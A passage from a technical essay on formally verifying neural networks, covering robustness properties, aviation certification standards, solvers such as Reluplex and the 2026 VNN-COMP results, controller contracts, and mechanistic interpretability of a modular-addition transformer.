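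The method gives loose limits even for networks A and B. If a pair of neuron values is measured by its length as a vector, each of A's two steps can magnify a change by at most √2, so the limit for the network is 2. B's steps have limits of √2 and √5, which gives about 3.2. Neither network actually magnifies a change, because both compute the absolute value of x, which never changes faster than x. The calculated limits are too high because the method treats the layers separately. A's two neurons are never both positive, and B's partly cancel, but using those facts requires knowing how the parts work together. Newer methods calculate tighter limits without that knowledge. Adversarial examples persist, however, and in 2026 George and colleagues still described networks as brittle under worst-case changes and shifts in the data.

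### Bounds from below and from above

In 2017 Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, explained why testing could not show that a network is safe from attack. Finding n inputs that make the network fail shows that there are at least n such inputs, but a defender needs to know that there are at most n. A network may resist a quick method of generating adversarial examples and still fail against a slower, more thorough search.

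Random testing can put an upper bound on how often a network fails in ordinary use. If a network failed on one input in 1,000, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests drawn at random from that use. Passing them all is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is lower. Mangal, Nori and Orso argue in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that probabilistic claims of this kind suit networks better than claims about every input. But this evidence does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker, and it no longer applies when ordinary use changes.

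Nobody can test a network on every possible input. A digit image with 784 pixels and 256 shades of grey has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions, and Dijkstra already considered 2⁵⁴ multiplications too many to test. Most of the possible images look like static and have no right answer. Goodfellow and Papernot therefore said that verification must begin by defining the legal inputs, the ones the network ought to classify correctly, but nobody has managed to define them for photographs of cats.

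Researchers usually settle for a robustness property, which requires the answer to stay the same within a small distance of a given image. Goodfellow and Papernot called these neighbourhoods "somewhat arbitrary". People choose them because everyone agrees that such small changes don't alter what the image shows. But many larger changes don't either. For example, shifting a photograph one pixel to the left can alter many pixel values a great deal. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, added that a defender cannot foresee every harmless-looking change an attacker might invent. A defender also cannot list all the future photographs whose neighbourhoods need checking.

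### What exact semantics can supply

A trained network is a program, and with fixed weights it is a particular mathematical function. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) lists non-determinism among the main obstacles to testing such systems, but non-determinism arises mostly in training, in systems that keep learning, and in those that pick answers at random. The network has no loops or pointers to complicate a proof, and it meets Hoare's requirement of a defined meaning better than many ordinary programs do.

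Verification tools often work on a converted copy of a network and assume exact arithmetic, so they may prove things about a different function from the one the computer runs. For example, when x = 0.00000001, exact arithmetic gives B(x) = x for network B. But with 32-bit floating-point numbers, the usual format, x + 10 rounds to 10. A computer working from left to right then returns 0, and one that combines the two 10s first returns 2x. The error is tiny here, but George and colleagues cite work in which rounding errors invalidated proved claims of robustness.

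TorchLean defines networks in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. It uses one description of a network, with a stated meaning for every operation, to run the network, calculate its slopes and check proofs about it. TorchLean proves that if the slope rule for each operation is right, backpropagation calculates the right slopes for the whole network. This is classical compositional reasoning. The fast code for graphics processors is still trusted without proof. The proof also concerns operations such as multiplication and ReLU, whose roles people chose, and does not show what any particular weight is for.

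The code that trains networks can be proved correct as well. Selsam, Liang and Dill built a training system called Certigrad in an earlier version of Lean (*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, 2017). It handles models that make random choices, so the slopes it calculates vary from run to run. Their main theorem is that these slopes average to the true slope.

The Certigrad paper illustrates the method with the function log(1 + eˣ), whose slope is eˣ/(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer writes 1/(1 + eˣ) instead. A test at x = 0 would miss the mistake because both formulas give 0.5, but at x = 2 the correct slope is about 0.88 and the programmer's formula gives about 0.12. An attempt to prove the code correct gets stuck on the claim that the two formulas are equal. That claim is false, and it contains the formula the programmer should have written. In Certigrad,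 the proof exposed two errors in a short piece of code for storing intermediate results.

Certigrad took 7% longer than TensorFlow, a widely used system, for each pass through the training data. Its proof assumed exact real numbers and relied on an unverified library for operations on tables of numbers. Work on such proofs continued with TorchLean and *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (2026).

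Verified training code would prevent errors in computing the slopes, which are hard to notice because a network trained with slightly wrong slopes may still learn something. But it would not prevent training from producing network B. On examples between −10 and 1,000, B's loss is zero and so is every slope, so a correct training program that reached B would stop there.

### Ordinary software without a specification

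Much ordinary software has no full specification either. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made this point about payroll software in 1979, and Marijan and Gotlieb trace the corresponding problem in testing to Elaine Weyuker, who in 1982 described programs as "non-testable" when nobody can tell whether their output is right. One remedy is to run several programs meant to do the same job and investigate any disagreement, as was done with C compilers using Csmith. The C standard can be used to decide which compiler is right, but when two copies of ResNet-50 disagree about a photograph, a person has to look at the photograph to decide.

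This reply largely succeeds against the claim that a missing specification sets networks apart. Verification has always been able to prove useful partial properties, as Infer does for memory errors, and people can state partial properties of networks too. The reply is weaker against the problems with parts and contracts. Even if nobody can specify a whole payroll system, the function that calculates overtime has a name and a purpose, and somebody can say what it should return. A programmer can write a contract for that function before the rest is specified. A trained network usually has no such function to start from.

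### Aviation

Aviation has built its software safety rules on that difference. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, developers trace code to requirements. For example, a requirement might say that a warning must sound if the landing gear is up below a certain height. A reviewer can find the if-statement that does this, and can also ask which requirement any other line serves. A reviewer who asked the same about the numbers in network B would find that the 10 serves no requirement in the specification of absolute value. The question has no useful answer for a network with millions of weights.

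SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out to explain why the existing standards cannot be relied on for machine learning. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have since been drafting a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) says that people cannot directly understand the design of a trained model and that its details do not trace to what the system is for, which is much as the classical argument would describe the gap.

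The draft standard treats the model and its data processing as one component with its own requirements, and sets rules for the data, the training and the measured performance, without trying to restore traceability inside the model. EASA takes a similar approach. It asks developers how they chose and labelled their data, whether the data represent the conditions of use, how they tested the model on unusual cases, and how they will notice if its performance declines in service. These questions directly address weak contracts and underspecification, but developers answer them mostly with evidence from tests and records, whereas under DO-178C an assessor could also ask what each part of the code was for.

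None of this is settled yet. The first ballot on the draft standard drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee's target of June 2026 has passed. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December, with supporting reports to follow in mid-2027. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA's summary of its recent work, written for a September 2026 conference, lists the first proposal and a further draft of its guidance, but not the second proposal.

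The first edition of the standard will also have a narrow scope. It will cover only models that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, which avoids some of the trouble Sculley and colleagues described. It will go no higher than level C, the middle of aviation's five levels of criticality, so developers will not be able to use it for a component whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

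## Proving properties of a network without explaining its parts, 2010 to 2026

An assessor who cannot tell what each weight in a network is for can still ask whether the network ever gives a particular wrong answer, such as advising an aircraft that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead. Since about 2010, researchers have built programs called solvers that can answer some of these questions for every input in a stated range. A solver treats the weights as numbers in a calculation, so nobody has to explain what any neuron does.

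### A property and its cases

A solver starts from a network f, a precondition P on the inputs and a postcondition Q on the outputs. The claim to settle is

for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

The claim is Hoare's triple with a network as the program. The solver searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the precondition P but whose output violates the postcondition Q. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the claim.

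Robustness properties have this form. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write robustness around a known input x̂ as

for every x, if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ,

where ‖ ‖ measures distance, ε is how far the input may move and δ is how far the output may move in response. For a classifier, the postcondition is usually that the label stays the same. With the most common measure of distance, the precondition allows every pixel to change by up to ε at once. That covers far too many images to test, but two inequalities per pixel are enough to describe them all.

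A robust answer can still be wrong. Network B returns 10 for every input from −30 to −10, so it is robust around −20, but the correct answer at −20 is 20.

To prove something about B, a solver can use the fact that a ReLU does only two things. It is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and returns zero. Once the solver has chosen one of these for every neuron, the whole network reduces to a linear expression, and standard methods for linear inequalities can settle the question. Suppose the claim is that B returns |x| for every x from −20 to 20:

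| ReLU(x) | ReLU(x + 10) | Inputs in this case | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 0 to 20 | 2x − (x + 10) + 10 = x |
| inactive | active | −10 to 0 | −(x + 10) + 10 = −x |
| inactive | inactive | −20 to −10 | 10 |
| active | inactive | none | |

The claim holds in the first two rows and fails in the third, where x = −20 is a counterexample. The tester who tried a million inputs from −10 upwards missed this fault, but the solver finds it without using any information about what the number 10 was for.

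The difficulty is that a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella made an early attempt in 2010. Their networks used a smooth curve instead of the ReLU, so they approximated the curve with straight pieces and gave the result to a general-purpose solver. If the solver returned a counterexample that did not hold for the real network, they refined the approximation and tried again. The method could handle networks of about 20 neurons.

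The next big step was *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a solver designed for ReLUs. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities, and puts off choosing cases for as long as possible. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and allows their values to violate the ReLU function temporarily.

The paper's worked example has the same equations as network A. The two ReLUs have inputs b₁ = x and b₂ = −x and outputs f₁ and f₂, and the network's output is y = f₁ + f₂. Reluplex has to determine whether some x from 0 to 1 gives a y from 0.5 to 1. It starts with every variable at 0. That makes y too small, so it raises y to 0.5, and then f₁ to 0.5 to keep the sum right. The first ReLU's output is now 0.5, but it should be 0 because its input is 0. Reluplex raises b₁ to 0.5, which forces x to 0.5 and b₂ to −0.5. The second ReLU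 should return 0 for this input, and f₂ is already 0, so Reluplex has found a solution, x = 0.5, without splitting any ReLU into cases.

If Reluplex has to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive. Each case narrows the possible values of other variables, which often determines whether other ReLUs are active or inactive. Katz and colleagues found that after Reluplex split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the rest frequently needed no splitting.

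They tested Reluplex on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Engineers had originally stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was uncomfortably large for certified aircraft hardware. The networks needed less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs and takes five measurements: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Engineers had tested the system on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out bad advice in situations they did not cover.

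These are four of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tried to prove:

| Situation | Claim | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold (lower is better) | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching | Never advises "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tried | 8 hours |
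| Large vertical separation | Never advises a strong turn | No answer for the one network tried | |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | Advises only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the one network tried | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row revealed a real fault, because the network disagreed with the original table on that input. Signs of this had already appeared in simulations, and the engineers planned to retrain the network.

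Katz and colleagues also proved some robustness properties. For one input, they took 6 seconds to prove that the advice stayed the same within a distance of 0.01, but four hours to prove it for a distance of 0.1. In a larger neighbourhood, more ReLUs could be either active or inactive, so the solver has more cases to consider.

The best general-purpose solver solved only three of eight simple problems about two of the networks within four hours. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. It could handle networks about ten times larger than its predecessors could, but these were still tiny by the standards of image recognition.

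### Bounds that keep the relations between neurons

Later solvers usually begin with interval propagation, a faster calculation that works out a range for each neuron from the ranges of its inputs, layer by layer. If the resulting output range satisfies the postcondition, the proof is finished without case analysis.

Take x between −1 and 1. In network A, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. In network B, 2·ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x + 10) lies between 9 and 11. The smallest possible total is 0 − 11 + 10 = −1 and the largest is 2 − 9 + 10 = 3. Interval propagation therefore gives

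- [0, 2] for network A
- [−1, 3] for network B.

The true range of both is [0, 1]. Every step of the calculation was sound, but it combined values that cannot occur together. The sum in network A could reach 2 only if x were 1 for one neuron and −1 for the other.

Splitting the input range at zero gives the true output range for A. When x is between 0 and 1, A's second neuron returns 0, so the sum is between 0 and 1, and the half from −1 to 0 gives the same answer. For B, splitting isn't enough. On the half from 0 to 1, 2·ReLU(x) is between 0 and 2 and 10 − ReLU(x + 10) is between −1 and 0, which gives a range of [−1, 2]. Writing each neuron's value as an expression in x, as well as a range, fixes this. On this half, the network is 2x − (x + 10) + 10, which simplifies to x and so lies between 0 and 1. On the other half, it simplifies to −x, which also lies between 0 and 1.

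Solvers can often do this without splitting, by enclosing each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. It is also never below the line a·x, for any slope a from 0 to 1. B's other neuron is active over the whole range, so its value is exactly x + 10, and B equals 2·ReLU(x) − x. The upper line gives

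B(x) ≤ (x + 1) − x = 1

and the lower line gives

B(x) ≥ 2ax − x = (2a − 1)x.

With a = 0, this lower bound can be as low as −1, but with a = ½ it is 0 everywhere, so the calculation gives the true range, [0, 1]. A solver can search for good slopes using the same kind of optimisation that trains networks.

In a deep network, the lines leave some slack at every layer, so the final bounds may be too loose to prove the property. If they are, the solver uses branch and bound, which splits a neuron or an input range in two, recalculates the bounds for each half, and continues with the pieces that are still undecided.

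An interval is a kind of contract for a neuron, under which its output stays within a given range if its inputs stay within theirs. Intervals are easy to combine, but they discard the relations between neurons. The part-by-part argument for network A used one such relation, that at least one of the two neurons is always zero. A person can see this because A's neurons have understandable functions. Solvers recover some of these relations by algebra and the rest by brute force.

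### What solvers could do in 2026

Developers have compared their solvers in an annual competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A solver earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one.

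The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding counterexamples in 1,182. It combines adjustable straight-line bounds with branch and bound, and runs on graphics processors. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, solved 1,551. It looks for a counterexample and then tries straight-line bounds without splitting.

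The winner's 94% success rate does not show that the problem is nearly solved, because the participants chose the main track's problems by vote and many of the networks are small. Almost a third of the problems are about two networks with roughly 4,000 weights each. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million weights, accounts for only 18 problems, some of which allow just one pixel to change. One set of problems uses transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. The people who proposed these had cut them down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights so that solvers could manage them. Large language models have tens of thousands of times as many weights.

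The two networks with 4,000 weights classify sentences, for instance by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, the coordinates of a point. The researchers took a sentence, made variants with the same meaning, and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The solver must show that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the language model, and a new phrasing of the question may produce a point outside the box.

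The competition also showed that solvers, like other programs, have bugs. Eight of the thirteen entries gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. An early version of a tool called Agate gave 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A solver that claims a proof usually gives only its verdict, so the organisers can catch a false claim only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. They therefore include some problems with counterexamples they have hidden. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds if an extensive search finds no violations, which its developer acknowledges is not a sound proof. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs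 that an independent program can check, as Coq and Isabelle do for ordinary software.

### Why some problems stay hard

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is fast, but a fast method that always found one or showed that none existed would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

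Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". For each clause, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c)),

where a, b and c are 1 if the corresponding part of the clause is true and 0 if it is false. If all three are false, this is 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. If two are true, it is 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1, and one or three also give 1. The network then adds up the results for all n clauses. The sum can reach n only if some choice satisfies every clause, so a solver that can tell whether the output ever reaches n has solved the puzzle. A few more ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

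NP-completeness does not determine how quickly the running time must grow, so researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI system's refutation of the hypothesis, with a proof checked in Lean, and Anthropic published a second refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Lance Fortnow (2026) described OpenAI's release in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Running-time lower bounds for verification that depended on the hypothesis therefore lost their support. The refutation does not by itself provide a faster solver for networks, since translating a network into 3-SAT can make the problem much larger. The NP-completeness result still stands because it never depended on the hypothesis.

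These are worst cases, and practical difficulty depends heavily on how a network is written. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen contributed a tool to the competition that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. A simple way to do this is to replace a value x that always lies between 1 and 2 with

1.5 + ReLU(x − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − x).

This always equals x, but it adds two ReLUs that the solver cannot settle in advance. Training has no reason to avoid such arrangements.

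Some researchers therefore train networks to be easy to verify. For the competition, Konstantin Kaulen selected problems from six image classifiers that a recent method of this kind had produced. He had first run α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. Four of the networks classify photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images:

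| Network | Largest change to each colour value | Accuracy | Accuracy with a robustness proof | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

For changes of up to 2/255, the wide network was more accurate than the standard one, but the solver proved fewer of its answers robust, probably because it timed out more often. Training for the larger change of 8/255, about 3% of the full range, made the proofs easier to settle but greatly reduced accuracy.

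### Proofs about exact numbers

Rounding can make a proved property false on the computer. For example, a solver that assumes exact arithmetic can prove that B's output is greater than zero for every x from 0.00000001 to 1, but the rounding described earlier can make a computer return 0 at the lower end of that range.

In 2025 Attila Szász and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this gap. They built networks that behave differently depending on the order and precision of the computer's calculations, and these misled every solver they tested. The attack worked even on solvers that track their own rounding errors, because these solvers bound the network's exact output rather than the output it returns when deployed.

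Rounding errors in the solver are a further problem. Reluplex used floating-point numbers for speed. After every 5,000 steps it measured the accumulated error, and if the error was above one millionth, it restored its equations from the originals. Katz and colleagues said this increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee they were correct.

In earlier competitions, the organisers allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the precondition by a tiny amount, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be marked correct. One would be credited with proving the original property and the other with refuting a slightly different one. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the precondition exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still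 gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because a different computer or software version could still change the verdict in borderline cases.

Most solvers read networks in a file format called ONNX, which has no formal definition of the kind Hoare wanted for programming languages. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, only as taking an input and a filter and computing the output. For some other operations, it refers readers to the documentation of particular software libraries.

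### Inputs nobody has listed

A robustness proof covers one neighbourhood of one input. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that nobody can define the legal inputs for most tasks, so specifications usually cover small regions around the training examples. Two photographs of the same cat taken a second apart can differ by far more than 2/255 in many pixels, so a new photograph will normally fall outside every checked region.

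Based on the 66.0% figure in the table above, the solver should be able to prove the network's correct answer robust for about two-thirds of new photographs from the same source as the test images. Like ordinary test accuracy, this is a statistical estimate that may not hold if the source changes. If there is time, an operator could also run the solver on each new photograph as it arrives, but a proof would only show that small changes to the photograph don't change the label. The label could still be wrong.

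Katz and colleagues tried to prove global robustness, which requires any two inputs within a given distance of each other to produce similar outputs. Their solver had to handle two copies of the network, with twice as many ReLUs, and could not limit the cases to a small neighbourhood around one input. They succeeded only with small networks.

The aircraft networks are better suited to verification because they have five inputs, each with a physical meaning. An engineer can describe "directly ahead and approaching" as ranges of distance, angle and speed, and the solver then checks every encounter within those ranges, including ones nobody has recorded.

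### A network as one part of a larger proof

Whether aircraft stay apart depends on how they move and what the rest of the software does, as well as on the network's advice, so proving that the advice is always sensible is not enough. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) splits the proof that the whole system is safe into two parts, linked by a contract that the network must meet. A solver proves that the network meets the contract. A theorem prover, which helps people write proofs and checks them, is used to prove that the system is safe with any controller that meets the contract. A tool called Vehicle connects the solver and the theorem prover.

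Their main example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind, which Boyer, Green and Moore had used years earlier for an ordinary program. The road is 6 units wide, and the goal is to prove that the car always stays within 3 units of the centre. A sensor measures the car's position with an error of at most 0.25, and the wind changes by at most 1 in each time step. The controller receives the current and previous sensor readings and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity.

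The contract for the controller follows from how the car moves. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be its positions at three successive times. In each step, the car moves by its velocity plus the wind. Between the first two times it moved by p₁ − p₀, and in the next step it would move by the same amount again if nothing changed. The controller adds a change c to the velocity, and the wind shifts by some amount d, so

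p₂ = p₁ + (p₁ − p₀) + c + d = 2p₁ − p₀ + c + d.

The controller doesn't know the positions, only the readings s₀ = p₀ + e₀ and s₁ = p₁ + e₁, where e₀ and e₁ are the sensor errors. In terms of the readings,

p₂ = (c + 2s₁ − s₀) − 2e₁ + e₀ + d.

The last three terms can add up to at most 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.75 in either direction. The car has 3 units on each side, so it is safe if the part in brackets is always less than 1.25 in size. The readings of a car on the road are never more than 3.25 from the centre. This gives the contract that Daggitt and colleagues use:

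if |s₀| ≤ 3.25 and |s₁| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2s₁ − s₀| < 1.25.

Suppose the readings are 1 and then 2, so the car is drifting outwards. The contract requires c to be between −4.25 and −1.75, which is a firm correction towards the centre.

The rest of the proof is an induction like the one behind Hoare's loop rule. The invariant is that the last two positions were both on the road. If that is true, the readings satisfy the precondition, so the contract applies and the next position is on the road too. If the car starts at rest in the middle of the road in still air, the invariant is true at the start and stays true forever. Tools that instead calculate step by step all the states a system with a network could reach rarely get beyond a few hundred steps.

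A solver can check the contract because it is a linear claim about the network's inputs and output. There is one complication, which Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues describe in *Vehicle*, an earlier paper on the same car. The theorem prover works with distances on the road, but networks usually train better on numbers between 0 and 1. In the earlier paper the software therefore converts a reading s to (s + 4)/8, and the limits of −3.25 and 3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. If x₀ and x₁ are the converted current and previous readings, a violation in one direction becomes

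16x₀ − 8x₁ + c ≤ 2.75,

with a similar inequality for the other direction. Nobody would recognise this as a statement about a car. Someone who wrote it by hand for the solver, and wrote the original contract separately for the theorem prover, could easily make the two disagree. Vehicle generates both from one specification in the original units. It can also turn that specification into a loss function, so that training favours networks that meet the contract.

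The solver in these examples is Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. Once Marabou has confirmed the contract, Vehicle exports the result to the theorem prover as an assumption about a function whose internals are hidden. Later proofs built on circuits, by contrast, use the network's internals. Daggitt and colleagues completed the proof for the car in four theorem provers: Agda, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Imandra. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle can also check that the network file has not changed since Marabou examined it.

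The trusted base is larger than seL4's because it includes Marabou and Vehicle's translation as well as the theorem prover. The proof is also subject to the mismatch between exact and floating-point arithmetic. But a developer can retrain the network as often as necessary, and the proof about the car remains valid as long as the solver confirms the contract each time. Maurer claimed this benefit for contracts in 1979, and Sculley and colleagues found it missing in machine learning systems.

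A more realistic example in the 2026 paper is a device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose from the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The contract requires that the dose is not negative and that the current concentration plus the highest concentration the new dose can cause never exceeds a safe limit. A Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines then shows that the concentration stays within the limit after any number of doses, provided it has started to fall before each new dose. A network that always gave a dose of zero would satisfy the contract, much as a function that always returns 0 satisfied the weak specification of the absolute value. The proof therefore rules out an overdose in the model of the patient but does not show that the treatment works.

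For the car, a programmer could also enforce the contract without proving anything about the network. The formula c = s₀ − 2s₁ always satisfies the contract, so a few lines of ordinary code could check the network's answer at each step and use the formula whenever the answer is outside the limits. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of arrangement, in which a monitor checks the network and switches to a simple, verified controller if something looks unsafe. This works only if the monitor can detect an unsafe answer and a safe alternative is available.

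### From sensor readings to photographs

Suppose the car estimates its position from a camera image instead. The proof requires an estimate within 0.25 of the truth, so a second network that processes the images would need a contract guaranteeing that, for every image the camera could take when the car is at position p, the network's output is within 0.25 of p. The postcondition is easy to write, but the precondition would have to define, as a condition on pixels, every image the camera could take from a given position in any light or weather. The monitor doesn't help, because it has no other source for the car's position.

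Zheng and colleagues describe the same difficulty for vehicles and robots in general. Safety requirements are about objects and their positions, but a perception network receives pixels. The researchers propose that such a network should output how uncertain its answer is and under what conditions the answer is reliable, and should be able to output "unknown". They also want developers to write contracts that state these assumptions, but they acknowledge that someone must still produce evidence that the network meets its contract. For large networks, they expect much of that evidence to come from testing.

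Some of the competition's problems replace the missing definition with a second network. In one set, a generator turns a distance and four other numbers into a picture of a vehicle at that distance, and a perception network estimates the distance from the picture. The solver treats the two as a single network with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the input distance. This gives the perception network a precise precondition, that the generator can produce the picture from inputs in the stated range. It also adds the generator to the trusted base, because the proof applies to a real camera only if the generator can produce every picture the camera might take.

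Another set of proofs uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of real rooms to calculate how each pixel changes as a camera moves. These proofs cover real camera movements rather than arbitrary pixel changes, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

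## Recovering the parts of a trained network, 2020 to 2026

A solver can prove that a network meets a contract even if nobody knows what its neurons are for, but so far this has worked only for fairly small networks and for inputs that someone can describe precisely. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to explain a trained network's behaviour by finding out what its parts compute. If they could do this reliably, they could argue from the parts to the whole, as programmers do.

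### Weights as compiled code

Researchers often compare this work to reverse engineering a compiled program. A compiler discards the source code's comments and most of its names, but an engineer can still infer a lot from the processor instructions alone. For example, a memory location that goes up by 1 on every pass through a loop is probably a counter. In a network, the weights correspond to the instructions and the neurons' outputs to the contents of memory. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues began publishing circuits they had found in an image classifier. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out one identifiable computation.

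A few transformers are compiled from programs, using a tool called Tracr that turns code written in a small language into weights. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tested a method that scores every connection in a network. They used transformers trained to carry out the same computations as compiled ones, with the same circuits but with weights more like those of ordinary networks, so they knew the correct circuits. In the median of 16 test cases, a connection from the true circuit scored higher than one from outside it about 95% of the time. But they knew of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer, so nobody can check a method's answers there.

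The comparison strains because nobody wrote source code for a trained network. A compiler also never keeps two variables in one memory location while the program still needs both, whereas a network may do something similar all the time. Suppose a network has room for two numbers but has to keep track of three features, meaning properties of the input such as "contains a quotation mark". It can give each feature a pair of numbers:

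- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the sum of the pairs for the features that are present. To read a feature, it multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that feature's pair, adds the two products and applies a ReLU. If only feature 1 is present, the stored numbers are 1 and 0. The readings before the ReLU are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the ReLU correctly turns into 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the stored numbers are 0.5 and 0.87, and each feature reads as 0.5 instead of 1.

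This arrangement lets a network represent more features than it has neurons, and it works well if the features rarely occur together. But the first stored number has no single function, because it helps represent all three features.

### A transformer that adds on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave an unusually detailed account of a trained network. The network, a transformer, adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. This means that 113 is subtracted if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

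The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, so by then it had learned something more general than a list of answers.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, it represents a by the sine and cosine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, which the network does using the standard identities

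cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is largest when a + b − c is 0 or a multiple of 113, which means c is the right answer.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 is 8 × 14 = 112 steps around a circle of 113, so it scores 0.998 instead of 1. With k = 35, the same answer scores −0.99. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, an answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4, and an answer that is off by 1 scores about −2.

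### Removing and replacing the parts

Regular patterns in the weights first suggested this account, but weights can contain patterns that play no part in the answers. Nanda and colleagues therefore tested the account by changing the network. If the account was right, some changes should do no harm and others should ruin the network's performance. They measured the loss, which would be 4.73 for a network that gave all 113 answers equal probability.

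| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons by formulas with a single frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' outputs that represent the sine and cosine of w(a + b) | 0.00000006 |
| Remove everything but the five frequencies from the final scores | 0.00000007 |
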